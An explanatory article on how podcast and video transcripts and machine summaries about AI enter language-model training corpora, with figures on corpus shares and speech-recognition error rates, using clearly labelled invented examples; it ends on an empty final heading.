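# Machine-transcribed and machine-summarized media about AI in the training data of language models

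## How does talk about AI become training text?

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Developers train it by having it predict text from an enormous collection, called the training corpus, and adjusting it to improve its predictions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use these models. Much of the corpus was originally written, but some of it consists of software transcripts of podcast interviews, conference talks and videos.

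Speech about AI is a special case because the models that learn from it are also its subject. A researcher can discuss a finding the week it appears, and a long interview may be the only record of how some experts think, as the librarian Hana Lee Goldin points out in *Podcast transcripts are an untapped research goldmine* (2026). The resulting text can contain mistakes, which a model may then learn along with the research.

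In an invented example, a podcast host records an hour-long video interview with a researcher who studies how language models behave. When the host asks what her team changed in an experiment, she names the wrong term and corrects herself: "The softmax, uh, no, the temperature, we did lower that." Softmax is the function that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities, and temperature is a setting that controls how random the model's output is. Later she puts a chart on the screen and jokes that the model is obviously plotting to take over the world.

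### From sound to words

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) is software that turns recorded speech into text. Its output, when no person has corrected it, is a machine transcript. Older ASR systems chained three components together, as Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026), in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, explain: one matched the audio to speech sounds, one matched the sounds to written characters, and one matched the characters to words and longer stretches of text. Behind this lay a simple piece of probability. For each candidate wording, the system combined how well the wording fitted the sound with how likely the wording was as a piece of language:

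P(words | sound) ∝ P(sound | words) × P(words)

The wording with the highest product became the transcript.

Newer systems combine the components in a single network, trained on years' worth of audio with matching transcripts, but the output still depends on both kinds of evidence. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (Bian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a current design from the Chinese company Alibaba. An audio encoder converts the recording into a series of numerical vectors, and a small adapter puts those vectors into a form that a language model can take as input. The language model, which is similar to those used in chatbots, then writes the transcript piece by piece, choosing each piece based on the sound and the words already written.

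Language patterns help ASR transcribe a good deal of mumbled speech. But when the sound is faint or the word is rare, the method still returns a probable string of words, so its errors tend to be fluent. Harrington, Wormald and Buckley ran a variant of Whisper, OpenAI's widely used ASR model, on recordings of thirteen young British men with regional accents, chatting in a quiet room with a microphone each. It transcribed "Gurmukhi", the name of a script for writing Punjabi, as "good monkey", and "I did look at that" as "I didn't look at that".

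The monkey is an obvious error, but only someone with the recording could catch the stray "didn't", because the sentence is grammatical and sounds almost like what the man said. The software also did not reliably show where it was guessing. It supplied words for most of the passages that the three linguists could not make out, and it left no mark where it skipped one.

Technical terms are prone to transcription errors for the same reason. Bian and colleagues tested a system on Mandarin speech with English terms mixed in. When it had only the current stretch of audio, it wrote "softmap" for "softmax" and "unique" for "unigram". It wrote both correctly when it was also given the text from earlier in the session, where the terms had already come up.

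Transcription tools sometimes hallucinate, producing fluent text where the recording contains no speech. In the summer of 2026, producers at *The Pulse*, a public radio show from Philadelphia, kept finding the full name of Aaron Ross Powell, who writes about politics, in transcripts of conversations that had nothing to do with him. Their transcription tool, which uses a version of Whisper, had inserted the name into pauses. The producers interviewed Powell about it for a Halloween episode, but Powell (2026) reports in *I Am Somehow the Ghost in NPR's Machine* that nobody found the cause.

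### What a perfect transcript still loses

Even when software transcribes every word of an interview correctly, a plain caption file doesn't show who is speaking, so a provocation from the host can read as a claim by the researcher being interviewed. Speaker labels fix this, and some shows publish them. TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 880 transcript*, from a podcast about AI, gives a name and a time for every turn. Labels are harder to produce automatically than words. Harrington, Wormald and Buckley cut their recordings down to one speaker each partly because automatic speech recognition systems have difficulty identifying who is talking.

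Transcripts also lose tone. In Radiolab's *The Alien in the Room* (2025), a producer says "Nobody cares about climate change, man", and the host has to tell listeners that everyone on the show, including the producer, does care. The full transcript includes this correction, but a short extract may leave it out. In the invented interview, nobody adds a correction because everyone in the room is laughing, so the transcript just shows an AI researcher stating that a model is plotting to take over the world.

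Careful transcribers mark laughter. The transcript of *Scientific American*'s "Will AI Audio Replace Podcasts?", for example, has "[laughs]" in the middle of its hosts' sentences. But these markers may be removed before a transcript enters a corpus. The *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026), a Dutch collection for training language models, removed markers such as "[laughter]" and "[music]" from its YouTube transcripts as far as possible. This cleaning is sensible for most purposes, but it can remove the only evidence that a remark about AI takeover was a joke.

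Transcripts also lose the pictures. When a guest says "you can see it drop off here", the chart is missing, and the transcript of a live model demonstration may contain little more than "oh, wow". A text-only corpus cannot include images, but some projects do keep them. *MERLOT* (2021), an early model trained on video and speech together, matched the words of each transcript to frames of the video.

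### Four kinds of text

Text derived from speech comes in four main kinds, which differ in how closely they follow the recording. Here is the guest's answer about the temperature as it might appear in each, if the ASR system made the same error with "did" that Harrington, Wormald and Buckley observed.

| Kind of text | The guest's answer (invented) |
|---|---|
| Human captions | The softmax... uh, no, the temperature. We did lower that. |
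| Raw machine transcript | the soft max uh no the temperature we didn't lower that |
| Polished transcript | We didn't lower the temperature. |
| Machine summary | The team left the temperature setting unchanged. |

The error is the same in the last three rows, but it looks more and more like a fact.

Human captions come from a person who listened to the recording. The AI safety researcher Daniel Filan, for example, has a helper for the transcripts of his interview podcast AXRP. But the label also covers automatic captions that a person has corrected. *Automatically Generated Captions*, guidance from the web standards body W3C, describes how a person can download YouTube's automatic captions, correct the spelling, grammar and timing, and upload the result. Correcting a draft is easier than starting from nothing, but the draft also influences what the corrector hears. Harrington, Wormald and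 Buckley, all trained in this kind of listening, missed several errors in their first rounds of review and needed several drafts of each transcript. Captions that a person has corrected may therefore still contain the machine's mistakes.

A raw machine transcript, the unedited output of an ASR system, can be easy to spot. YouTube's automatic captions may lack punctuation and capital letters, according to Stanford University IT's *YouTube* help page. Other caption text has punctuation but comes in short timed lines. The consultancy Info-Tech Research Group posted an interview with the host of an AI podcast in that form, with time codes interrupting its sentences.

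In a polished transcript, a language model has tidied the wording. This used to be a separate step after transcription. For *MERLOT*, a language model rewrote YouTube's automatic captions in a style closer to written English. The Alibaba system can instead polish the text while it recognises the speech, with a setting that makes it drop fillers and repetitions, resolve self-corrections and repair punctuation. It then produces only the polished text, so anyone who later wants to check the wording may have no rougher version to compare it with. The clean-up also removes false starts and mid-sentence changes of mind, which would have shown a reader that the speaker was thinking aloud.

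A language model produces a machine summary by condensing a transcript or recording, largely in its own words. The model can therefore add its own distortions to any errors the ASR system made.

### Three routes into a corpus

The most direct route is for a model developer to transcribe the audio. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes a corpus of public domain and openly licensed text that includes Whisper transcripts of videos from YouTube channels that consistently release original speech under an open licence. Commercial developers have disclosed less, but a 2024 New York Times investigation, republished by the NZ Herald, reported that OpenAI and Google both transcribed YouTube videos to obtain text for their models. A developer that works this way can transcribe the audio again with a better speech recognition system, as long as it keeps the recordings.

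The developer can also copy transcripts that a platform or a show has already published. More of these are available now because the largest podcast apps make transcripts automatically, as Goldin notes, and many shows post theirs on their websites. The GPT-NL builders took an existing collection of YouTube transcripts, selected those in English and Spanish, cleaned them, and used a translation model to translate them into Dutch. If the invented interview had been among them, a wrong "didn't" in the English captions would most likely have become a grammatical Dutch negation.

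The last route is through websites with no connection to the show. Some post whole transcripts, others post machine summaries, and the amount of human checking varies a lot. BulletPoint Podcast says it gets a transcript from the podcast's feed or a transcription service, uses a language model to turn it into an outline, and has an editor review the outline before it is published as a web page. Podsight, a site for finance podcasts, has no editor reviewing its summaries. A scheduled program transcribes new episodes, uses Google's Gemini to summarise them, and publishes the summaries on a searchable site.

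*How AI Learned to Talk and What It Means* (2025), a summary page for a real interview with the cognitive scientist Christopher Summerfield, shows the kind of text that machine transcription and summarization can produce. The page gives the episode's origin as "Unknown Source". It credits Google with a video model named "V03", evidently Veo 3, and mentions an AI lab called "Two Pharynx", which looks like a misheard name. Its list of companies includes the Catholic Church and "But I". The page also gives a readable and largely sensible outline of the conversation, which leaves little basis for a reader or a filter to reject it.

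One interview can become training text by all three routes, so a corpus might contain the developer's own transcript, the show's captions and a third party's summary of the same interview, with nothing linking them.

### From web page to model

Most developers collect text from podcast sites using crawlers, programs that follow links and save the pages they find. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, has run one for years and gives its archives away. Much of what it saves is junk, so developers remove unwanted documents before training, a step called corpus filtering. They usually use simple rules, a search for duplicates, and a quality classifier, a small model that scores documents so that developers can drop those with low scores. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that the web pages used to train OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, were filtered first with rules and deduplication,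 then with a classifier that kept only the best-scoring tenth.

We can only infer how the interview would score under such a filter. A caption file without punctuation might score badly because it doesn't look like the edited prose that people usually consider good writing. A tidy summary with headings might score better, even if it is less accurate. Deduplication would remove direct copies of the transcript but could easily leave the summary, because the two share few sequences of words.

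The model receives the remaining text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given "We didn't lower the", the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next, here "temperature". It does this by minimising −log P(next token | preceding tokens), averaged over the corpus. The calculation doesn't use the recording, so a wrongly transcribed sentence trains the model in the same way as a correct one.

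Developers train language models in stages. The first and by far the largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a huge and varied corpus. Midtraining follows, with less but better-selected data, often rich in mathematics, code and examples of instructions. Olmo 3's developers published the data for every stage, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports a midtraining run less than a fiftieth as long as pretraining. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term "midtraining" has no standard definition. According to *OctoThinker* (2025), it reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job advertisement in mid-2024.

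Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. Olmo 3 was first fine-tuned on example answers, then tuned on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for its own good answers. Crawled pages about the interview would normally enter the training data much earlier, during pretraining, or during midtraining if a developer thought them good enough to select.

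## How much of this text do training corpora contain?

In the best-documented open corpora, speech transcripts make up less than one percent of the training text, which is still billions of words. No one has measured how many of them are about AI.

### Open corpora

The builders of the Common Pile kept the fullest records. Many people on YouTube put an open licence on material they don't own, so the team hand-picked more than 2,000 channels that publish their own speech. It then used Whisper to transcribe over 1.1 million of their videos, which contain more than 470,000 hours of lectures, tutorials, reviews, speeches and vlogs. *The Common Pile v0.1* reports 21.5 GB of transcripts before filtering and 18.6 GB after. Filtering reduced the project's crawled web pages far more, from 260 GB to 58 GB.

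Developers repeat some sources and use only part of others, so a file's size doesn't determine how much it contributes to training. The Common Pile team trained two 7-billion-parameter models called Comma on a mixture of about a trillion tokens. That mixture included the YouTube transcripts once, and they made up 4.7 billion tokens, or 0.47% of the total.

The training data included most of the smaller sources six times, but the YouTube text only once. As a result, Hansard, the official record of debates in the British parliament, has three times the share of the YouTube text, though it is about half the size. The team set its weights partly by training small test models on single sources and partly by judgement, and it gives no separate reason for using the YouTube text only once. It also left the transcripts out of the "cool-down", a short final training stage, similar to midtraining, that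 uses selected high-quality text. This is the one open project that transcribed YouTube on this scale and published its recipe, and it gave the transcripts a fairly low weight.

The Pile, an older corpus from the volunteer research group EleutherAI, also has a YouTube component, but its captions come from people. To build it, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021, *The Pile*) had GPT-3 suggest search terms, mostly on educational topics, and looked up as many as 1,000 videos for each term. They downloaded only captions marked as human-generated, which gave them subtitles for 173,651 videos. These subtitles, each included twice, make up 0.60% of the Pile by size.

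According to *Datasheet for the Pile* (Biderman, Bicheno and Gao, 2022), video owners or volunteers added the Pile's YouTube captions. The datasheet lists GPT-J and GPT-NeoX among the models trained on the Pile. These models therefore learned from YouTube speech, but they are poor evidence that machine transcripts were already used as training data. A few of the uploaded captions may still have been machine drafts, though probably fewer than there would be now, because EleutherAI finished collecting in September 2020, two years before OpenAI released Whisper.

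YouTube-Commons is another collection of openly licensed YouTube transcripts. *Releasing Youtube-Commons* (2024), an announcement by Pleias, the French company that built it, lists 2 million videos and nearly 30 billion words. The word count includes translations, which is why it averages about 15,000 words per video, the equivalent of an hour and forty minutes of talk.

Oumi, a toolkit for training models, lists a version of YouTube-Commons among its pretraining datasets. This version has 22.7 million original and machine-translated transcripts and nearly 45 billion words, or about 2,000 words per transcript. The listing gives two totals for the number of videos, 2.06 million and 3.16 million. If each video has one original transcript, the originals contain between 4 and 6 billion words. The other 40 billion or so are translations of them, so a developer who trained on the full set would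 repeat each transcription error several times.

At least one corpus uses the original transcripts without the translations. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) includes transcripts of 2,063,066 videos among its roughly 2 trillion tokens and contains no machine-translated text. The transcripts are in a web portion that also includes Wikipedia and Stack Exchange and makes up 3.7% of the corpus. Their share can't exceed that figure, and 2 million transcripts of ordinary length would come to well under 1%. Pleias trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on the full corpus.

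It is less clear how much of YouTube-Commons was transcribed by software. Pleias explains in a later data card, *YouTube Commons and EUVoxCommons*, that it is making new transcripts with a current ASR model because YouTube's own are "frequently faulty". This suggests that the earlier releases used YouTube's transcripts, which can be automatic captions or ones that someone uploaded. The company plans to expand the collection to 4.36 million videos and nearly 1.1 million hours, about two-thirds of it in English.

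YouTube-Commons and the Common Pile both draw on openly licensed YouTube videos, so adding their totals could count some videos twice. The Common Pile excludes YouTube-Commons because of doubts about whether the licences came from the videos' real owners, but a video from a reliable channel could easily be in both.

### Commercial models

The best-known figure for a commercial model comes from a New York Times investigation, which the NZ Herald republished. Unnamed sources told the newspaper that an OpenAI team had transcribed more than one million hours of YouTube videos and fed the text into GPT-4. Two of them said that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had personally helped collect the videos. Retellings sometimes change the unit, as in the Pleias announcement, which has "more than 1 million transcripts". At the Common Pile's average of 25 minutes per video, a million transcripts would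 cover only about 420,000 hours.

The report doesn't establish how much of the text survived filtering or how often OpenAI repeated it in training. Developers also have a reason not to disclose these details. Gizmodo notes that days earlier YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, had called transcribing its videos for AI training a "clear violation" of the platform's rules.

Court cases could reveal more. A group of YouTube creators has accused Apple of scraping millions of videos to train its language models, according to Law360's *Apple Says YouTube AI Scraping Suit Fails Under DMCA*. Apple argues that the creators are suing under the wrong part of US copyright law, which leaves open how many videos it used, if any, and whether it transcribed their speech.

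### Podcasts

Litterer, Jurgens and Card (2024) built the largest open collection of podcast transcripts for research, not to train language models. *Mapping the Podcast Ecosystem with the Structured Podcast Research Corpus* describes how they tried to collect every English-language podcast episode from May and June 2020 that was still available through a public feed. They downloaded 1.3 million episodes from 247,000 shows and transcribed them with one of the smaller versions of Whisper to balance quality and speed. After removing the failures, they had 1.1 million transcripts containing 6.6 billion words. The corpus, known as SPoRC, is free for non-commercial use.

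SPoRC mainly shows how much transcribed speech is available. Its two months of podcasts in one language contain more words than the Common Pile got from all its YouTube channels. At the same rate, a year would give about 40 billion words, not counting shows that appear only as video. A developer could therefore get much more transcribed speech than the open corpora contain.

### From hours to shares

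Hours of audio sound enormous next to text, so it helps to convert them. At 150 words a minute, an hour of speech is about 9,000 words:

470,000 hours × 9,000 ≈ 4.2 billion words

1,000,000 hours × 9,000 = 9 billion words

The Common Pile's figures provide a check on the first result. Dividing its 21.5 GB of unfiltered transcripts by 4.2 billion words gives about five bytes per word, which is plausible for spoken English, including spaces. After filtering, the same text has roughly 1.3 tokens per word.

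Recent models train on far more text than this. Langlais and colleagues put the training data of DeepSeek v3, Gemma 3, Llama 4 and Qwen 3 at between 14 and 36 trillion tokens. The table shows what share of a 14-trillion-token corpus each collection would make up if a developer used it once.

| Collection | Who or what transcribed it | Tokens (approximate) | Share of 14 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
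| The Pile's YouTube Subtitles | People | 1.7 billion | 0.01% |
| Common Pile's YouTube text, filtered | Whisper | 4.7 billion | 0.03% |
| YouTube-Commons, originals only | Unclear for early versions | 5 to 8 billion | 0.04–0.06% |
| SPoRC | Whisper | 9 billion | 0.06% |
| One million hours, as reported for GPT-4 | Software, reportedly | 12 billion | 0.08% |

The figures for the Pile and the Common Pile are based on published counts, and the others use the ratio of 1.3 tokens per word. That ratio is probably too low for YouTube-Commons, since about a third of its text is not in English, and other languages often need more tokens per word. Even doubling the ratio would leave YouTube-Commons' share near a tenth of a percent.

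A developer would need transcripts of around 12 million hours of speech to fill 1% of a 14-trillion-token corpus. The Pleias data card estimates that OpenAI trained the third version of Whisper on about 5 million hours of audio. Transcripts of that much audio would fill about 0.4% of such a corpus, though there is no evidence that OpenAI used them this way.

These percentages can also mislead because they measure transcripts as a share of the whole corpus, including recipes, patents and computer code. The share of text about AI that comes from transcripts is more relevant to what a model learns about AI. If transcripts made up 0.5% of a corpus, and the proportion of text about AI were five times as high in them as in the rest, they would supply about 2.5% of the corpus's text about AI. Nobody knows the real multiple, which could be less than one.

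### Transcripts and summaries in crawled pages

These figures cover only speech that somebody collected on purpose. Crawlers also pick up transcripts from podcast websites and machine summaries from third parties, which corpus builders don't count separately. The largest part of the Pile, for example, is 227 GiB of text from Common Crawl. Gao and colleagues explain how they extracted and filtered this text, but they don't report how much of it began as speech.

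The Common Pile offers a little evidence that transcripts do enter training corpora this way. Its builders downloaded archived copies of about 330,000 independent wikis, then removed some that were largely collections of song lyrics or transcripts, because the people who posted them probably didn't own the rights. The transcripts may not have been machine-made or about AI, but they show that third-party transcript sites are common enough to turn up in bulk downloads and for a careful team to notice them.

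The Common Pile is otherwise a poor place to look for podcast summaries. Its crawled portion keeps pages from only 537 web domains, whose licences the team had checked, and the team avoided text by language models for legal reasons. Most developers use much broader crawls.

A count by web address would be a sensible start for those crawls. Langlais and colleagues used a similar method to compare their own collection with FineWeb, a widely used corpus based on Common Crawl, and found that very few of FineWeb's thousand largest domains appeared in both. Someone could compile a list of sites that publish podcast transcripts or machine summaries and count their pages in FineWeb. The total would be a minimum, since it would miss transcripts on personal blogs, company websites and other unlisted sites, but it would be the first estimate for machine summaries.

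### How much of it is about AI?

None of these projects reports what share of its transcripts is about AI, but it is unlikely to be large. When Litterer and colleagues sorted their podcasts by category, the biggest was religion, mostly recorded Christian sermons. However, SPoRC and the Pile both date from 2020, before ChatGPT made AI an everyday subject, so neither is a good guide to recent recordings. The Common Pile team collected its data more recently, in late 2024.

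Anyone with some time could produce a reasonable estimate, because the material is public. The dataset page *Creative Commons YouTube* offers the Common Pile's filtered transcripts, 998,104 documents in all. The simplest method is to draw some at random, have people read them, and count how many are mainly about AI. If the true share is p and the readers check n documents, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about

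1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If the true share is 1%, a sample of 1,000 documents gives a margin of error of plus or minus 0.6 percentage points. People reading the sample would find around ten relevant transcripts and learn little more than that the share is small.

They would do better to split the collection first. A keyword search can put every transcript that mentions, say, "language model" or "ChatGPT" into one group and everything else into another. The readers then sample both groups, and the overall estimate is

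p = W₁p₁ + W₂p₂

where W₁ and W₂ are the fractions of the collection in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the shares that the readers judge to be about AI. Take some invented numbers. The search flags 2% of the transcripts, and the readers find that 300 of 500 flagged ones really are about AI, along with 4 of 2,000 from the rest. The estimate is 0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.002, or 1.4%, with a margin of about 0.2 points. A simple random sample of the same 2,500 documents would have a margin of almost 0.5.

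The second group is worth checking, even though nearly everything in it is irrelevant, because machine transcripts misspell the words that a search depends on. A search for "softmax" won't find a lecture in which the software wrote "softmap" throughout. In the invented example, the four stray transcripts represent about 2,000 in the full collection, or one in seven of all those about AI.

A document count also gives a three-hour interview the same weight as a two-minute clip, although the interview supplies far more training text. YouTube-Commons records include the title, channel, date, language and word count of each transcript, according to a Princeton University library page. A researcher could therefore easily correct for length by dividing the number of words in the relevant transcripts by the number in the whole sample. They could also use the language fields to exclude translations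 and the dates to check whether the share rose after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

Each percentage point of the Common Pile's video transcript tokens that is about AI would amount to 47 million tokens. The percentage would not carry over to GPT-4 or any other commercial model. The open collections contain only videos whose owners chose a permissive licence, and the Common Pile narrows these to channels its team picked. A company that ignores licences can take any AI podcast or conference talk, and it has a reason to take many if it wants its model to be good at machine learning.

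## How often does speech recognition go wrong?

In ordinary conversation, the best current software gets wrong between one word in twenty and one in eight. It does better when people read aloud and much worse with some speakers. Many of the errors are obvious nonsense, but in one close study about a sixth of the errors read well and changed what the speaker meant.

### Word error rate

The standard measure is the word error rate (WER). To calculate it, someone first prepares a reference transcript, an accurate record of the words spoken. A program then lines up the machine transcript with the reference and counts the substitutions (S), where the software wrote a different word, the deletions (D), where it left a word out, and the insertions (I), where it added one. If the reference has N words,

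WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose the guest in the invented interview says "We did lower the temperature" and the software writes "We didn't lower temperature". It has replaced "did" with "didn't" and dropped "the", which makes two errors in five words, a WER of 40%. *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (2026) reports 84 substitutions, 46 deletions and 27 insertions in 484 words of noisy, overlapping speech from body-worn cameras, for a total of 157 errors and a WER of 32.4%.

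WER counts every error equally, however much it changes the meaning. Losing "the" does no harm, while the error in "didn't" reverses the guest's finding, yet each adds 20 points to the score. Harrington and colleagues give a simpler example. If someone says "I was at home", the transcripts "I was home" and "I was not at home" both have a WER of 25%.

The score also doesn't show how the errors are spread. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) gives the example of an eleven-sentence dictation with a WER of 9%. The errors could be single wrong words scattered through the text, or the software could have dropped an entire sentence and got the rest right.

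Researchers usually clean both transcripts before comparing them. They remove capitals and punctuation, write numbers in a standard form, and often delete fillers such as "um". This avoids penalising harmless differences of style, but it also means that the host's question "So the model is lying?" can lose its question mark and become a statement without affecting the WER. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (Beck, Beranek and colleagues, 2026) found that one extra set of cleaning rules lowered the WER of every system tested by about a percentage point.

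Some newer measures try to score meaning directly by converting both transcripts into numerical vectors and calculating how close the vectors are. Harrington and colleagues find the results hard to interpret because the damage an error does depends on what the conversation is about.

### Leaderboard scores

The best-known comparison of ASR systems is the Open ASR Leaderboard, run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the leaderboard and gives results for 86 systems as of March 2026. The main English ranking uses clips of up to 30 seconds from audiobooks, meetings, speeches, podcasts and other sources. The best system then had an average WER of 5.42%. By November, according to Harrington and colleagues, the leading systems averaged about 4.4%. The top system's error rate was around 2% on read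 speech and 5 to 12% on spontaneous speech.

A separate ranking covers longer recordings, which are closer to a podcast. These are the March results for some well-known systems:

| System | Average WER, short clips | Average WER, long recordings |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 5.83% | 7.32% |
| AssemblyAI Universal 3 Pro | 6.21% | 8.34% |
| Cohere Labs Transcribe | 5.42% | 9.73% |
| NVIDIA Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 | 6.32% | 10.7% |
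| OpenAI Whisper large-v3 | 7.44% | 11.2% |

The two columns mostly cover different recordings, so length isn't the only difference between them. The long recordings are company earnings calls, TED talks and interviews collected by linguists. None is a podcast, so even this ranking is only a rough guide to how well software transcribes podcasts.

Speed also matters when transcribing a whole platform. Srivastav and colleagues ran both systems on long recordings using a single data-centre GPU, and measured Whisper large-v3 at about 69 times real time and the slightly more accurate Parakeet at 1,000 times. At those speeds, one GPU would take about 285 days to transcribe the Common Pile's 470,000 hours of video with Whisper, and 20 days with Parakeet. Switching to a newer system can therefore sometimes produce better transcripts for less money.

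The software is probably less accurate than the leaderboard suggests, because developers can tune a system to a public test. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of such tuning using VoxPopuli, a test set of speeches from the European Parliament. About 3% of the words in its reference transcripts are wrong. For example, the transcripts often leave out a clearly audible opening "thank you".

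The six systems with the lowest word error rates (WER) on VoxPopuli were also the six that most often reproduced mistakes in the reference transcripts, in 18 to 30% of cases. Systems with a WER of 6.5% or more did so in at most 10% of cases. An accurate system should instead write what was said, including a "thank you" that the reference omits, and be marked wrong for it.

The researchers also silenced numbers in the recordings. On audiobooks from another public test, the top systems still wrote the exact missing number in up to about 40% of cases. When a generic synthetic voice read the same sentences, many systems reproduced fewer of the mistakes in the reference transcripts, which suggests they had learned to recognise the test recordings. Whisper was among the less affected models.

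In May 2026 the leaderboard's maintainers added recordings that developers can't see (Hugging Face, *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard*, 2026), but the default average still uses only the public ones.

New recordings make a fairer test. Beck and colleagues tested twelve open systems on 128.6 hours of previously unpublished speech from acted customer service calls. The most accurate, a model from Alibaba, had a WER of 7.4 to 8.3%, depending on how the researchers split the audio.

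Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 10.7% when people marked the start and end of each utterance, but 42.9% when a program cut the audio every 30 seconds. Each audio file contained only one side of the call, so it was silent whenever the other person spoke. Whisper often invents text during silence, which may explain much of the gap.

Error rates also vary by captioning service. *Lost in Transcription* (2026) compared seven services, including YouTube, Zoom and Otter, on fairly clear audio. Google Meet was the least accurate, with an average WER of 31%.

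### What the errors look like

To find out what a WER of about 10% means in practice, Harrington and colleagues went through every error by hand. They used CrisperWhisper, a Whisper variant designed to reduce hallucinations and keep hesitations in the transcript, to transcribe five minutes of speech from each of thirteen speakers from Bradford or Leicester. It made 1,341 errors, which affected about 10% of the content.

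| Type of error | Share of all errors | Spoken | Transcribed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | 59% | "music or radio" | "music already" |
| Deletion | 37% | "haven't had the thrill of putting lights on" | "haven't had the" |
| Insertion | 4% | "York" | "New York" |

Substitutions also seem to be the main error in machine transcripts of broadcast speech. *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) compares machine transcripts of 600 recordings with human ones, and substitutions were the most common error in most groups.

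Harrington and colleagues judged each substitution on whether it kept the original meaning, whether it made sense in context, and how much it sounded like the real words. The meaning was lost in 88.5% of cases, by a strict standard that counted changes as small as "I didn't know that" becoming "I don't know that". About half of the substitutions made no sense in context, so a reader might notice them.

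The more worrying group, 26.5% of the substitutions, made sense and sounded like the original but changed the meaning. For instance, "It's just where you live" became "It's just the way you live". Even someone checking the second version against the recording could easily miss the difference.

The software replaced and omitted pronouns more often than any other kind of word. In seventeen places it swapped one pronoun for another in an otherwise correct passage, as when "both of us" became "both of you". In an interview about research, that kind of error can misidentify who ran an experiment or whose model failed it.

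Deletions were often harmless, and around 30% of them occurred where the speaker hesitated or broke off. But the longest removed eleven seconds of speech, about fifty words. Insertions were rare and mostly tidied the grammar, but sometimes they changed the meaning. One man said "I don't know", abandoned the sentence and started another with "pop culture is". The software inserted "what" and joined the two into "I don't know what pop culture is".

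People who check transcripts miss some of these errors. In a pilot study that Harrington ran with another colleague, fewer than half of the participants corrected the wrong pronouns and place names, although the recordings were clear.

### Errors in an hour-long episode

An hour-long podcast episode has about 9,000 words. If the software makes errors at the rate that Harrington and colleagues found, and of the same kinds, the episode's transcript will contain

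9,000 × 10% = 900 errors

900 × 59% ≈ 531 substitutions

531 × 26.5% ≈ 141 substitutions that look and sound right but change the meaning

That is one hard-to-spot change of meaning every 25 seconds or so. The next table repeats the calculation with error rates from the leaderboard.

| Error rate | Errors in 9,000 words | Hard-to-spot changes of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4% (leading systems, short clips) | 396 | 62 |
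| 7.32% (best system, long recordings) | 659 | 103 |
| 10% (Harrington and colleagues) | 900 | 141 |
| 11.2% (Whisper large-v3, long recordings) | 1,008 | 158 |

These figures are only rough, mainly because speakers differ so much. Wormald and Harrington (2026), in *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition*, broke down the results for the same thirteen men by speaker. Although the recording conditions were equally good for all of them, the WER ranged from 3.06% to 32.39%. Nine of the men had rates between 6 and 8.5%, while the man with the highest rate accounted for 30% of all the errors. The calculation gives 43 hard-to-spot changes of meaning per episode at the lowest rate and 456 at the highest.

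It is hard to predict which speakers the software will transcribe badly. The man with the highest error rate spoke fast, articulated loosely and often broke off mid-word, while the man with the lowest spoke almost as fast but more clearly. Saying "um" a lot did little harm, because the software transcribed 93% of these hesitations correctly. Its accuracy was only 30 to 56% when people repeated or interrupted single words. A podcast guest who thinks aloud may therefore get a worse transcript than one who has told the same story many times.

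The mix of errors may also vary between systems. The 26.5% figure comes from one version of Whisper, and a system with a stronger language model might produce less nonsense. It would then make fewer errors, but a larger share of them would be plausible.

Different ways of counting errors add to the uncertainty. When CrisperWhisper turned "summer's" into "some of us", Harrington and colleagues counted one error, while a standard WER calculation would count three. But roughly one in seven of the errors they counted involved hesitations, broken-off words or fillers such as "yeah", and the leaderboard removes some of these before scoring.

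Podcasts are in some ways easier to transcribe than these recordings and in other ways harder. Many hosts are practised speakers with good equipment and an editor. But guests interrupt them, music plays between segments, and much of the vocabulary on a show about AI is technical. Many of the 141 changes would fall in small talk, where they hardly matter. None of these studies counted how many errors affect a claim that someone might rely on.

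### Accents

The calls that Beck and colleagues recorded cover fourteen varieties of English, with 10 to 16 speakers for each. The table shows the WER for eight of these varieties. The middle column gives the average for all twelve systems, and the other two are for the most accurate system and for Whisper.

| Accent | Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | Average of 12 systems | Whisper large-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 4.7% | 6.2% | 8.1% |
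| General American | 5.0% | 7.1% | 9.9% |
| African American Vernacular | 7.2% | 10.1% | 15.3% |
| British | 9.2% | 11.7% | 16.6% |
| Indian | 10.3% | 13.9% | 11.9% |
| Scottish | 11.1% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Chinese | 10.3% | 14.6% | 20.1% |
| Singaporean | 10.9% | 14.8% | 18.0% |

In all three columns, transcripts of people with a Chinese accent contain about twice as many errors as transcripts of people with a General American accent. Better software reduces the errors for both accents, but the ratio hardly changes. If the same holds for podcasts, a corpus records the views of American AI researchers more accurately than those of many of their colleagues.

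A new version can still make a large difference for a particular accent. Whisper large-v2 had a WER of 33.0% on Indian English, compared with 11.9% for large-v3. A corpus transcribed with the older version still contains the old errors unless someone has transcribed the audio again.

With so few speakers, the table partly reflects individual voices. Canadian English, for example, had an average WER of 9.9%, almost three points higher than General American, although the two accents are similar. Wormald and Harrington had the same problem. The software did better with speakers of Punjabi background than with the others, but there were only four others, and two of them articulated very loosely. The accent clearly did matter for one man from Bradford, where people often shorten "the" until it almost disappears. The software left the word out of phrases like "sit in the park".

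### Words that nobody said

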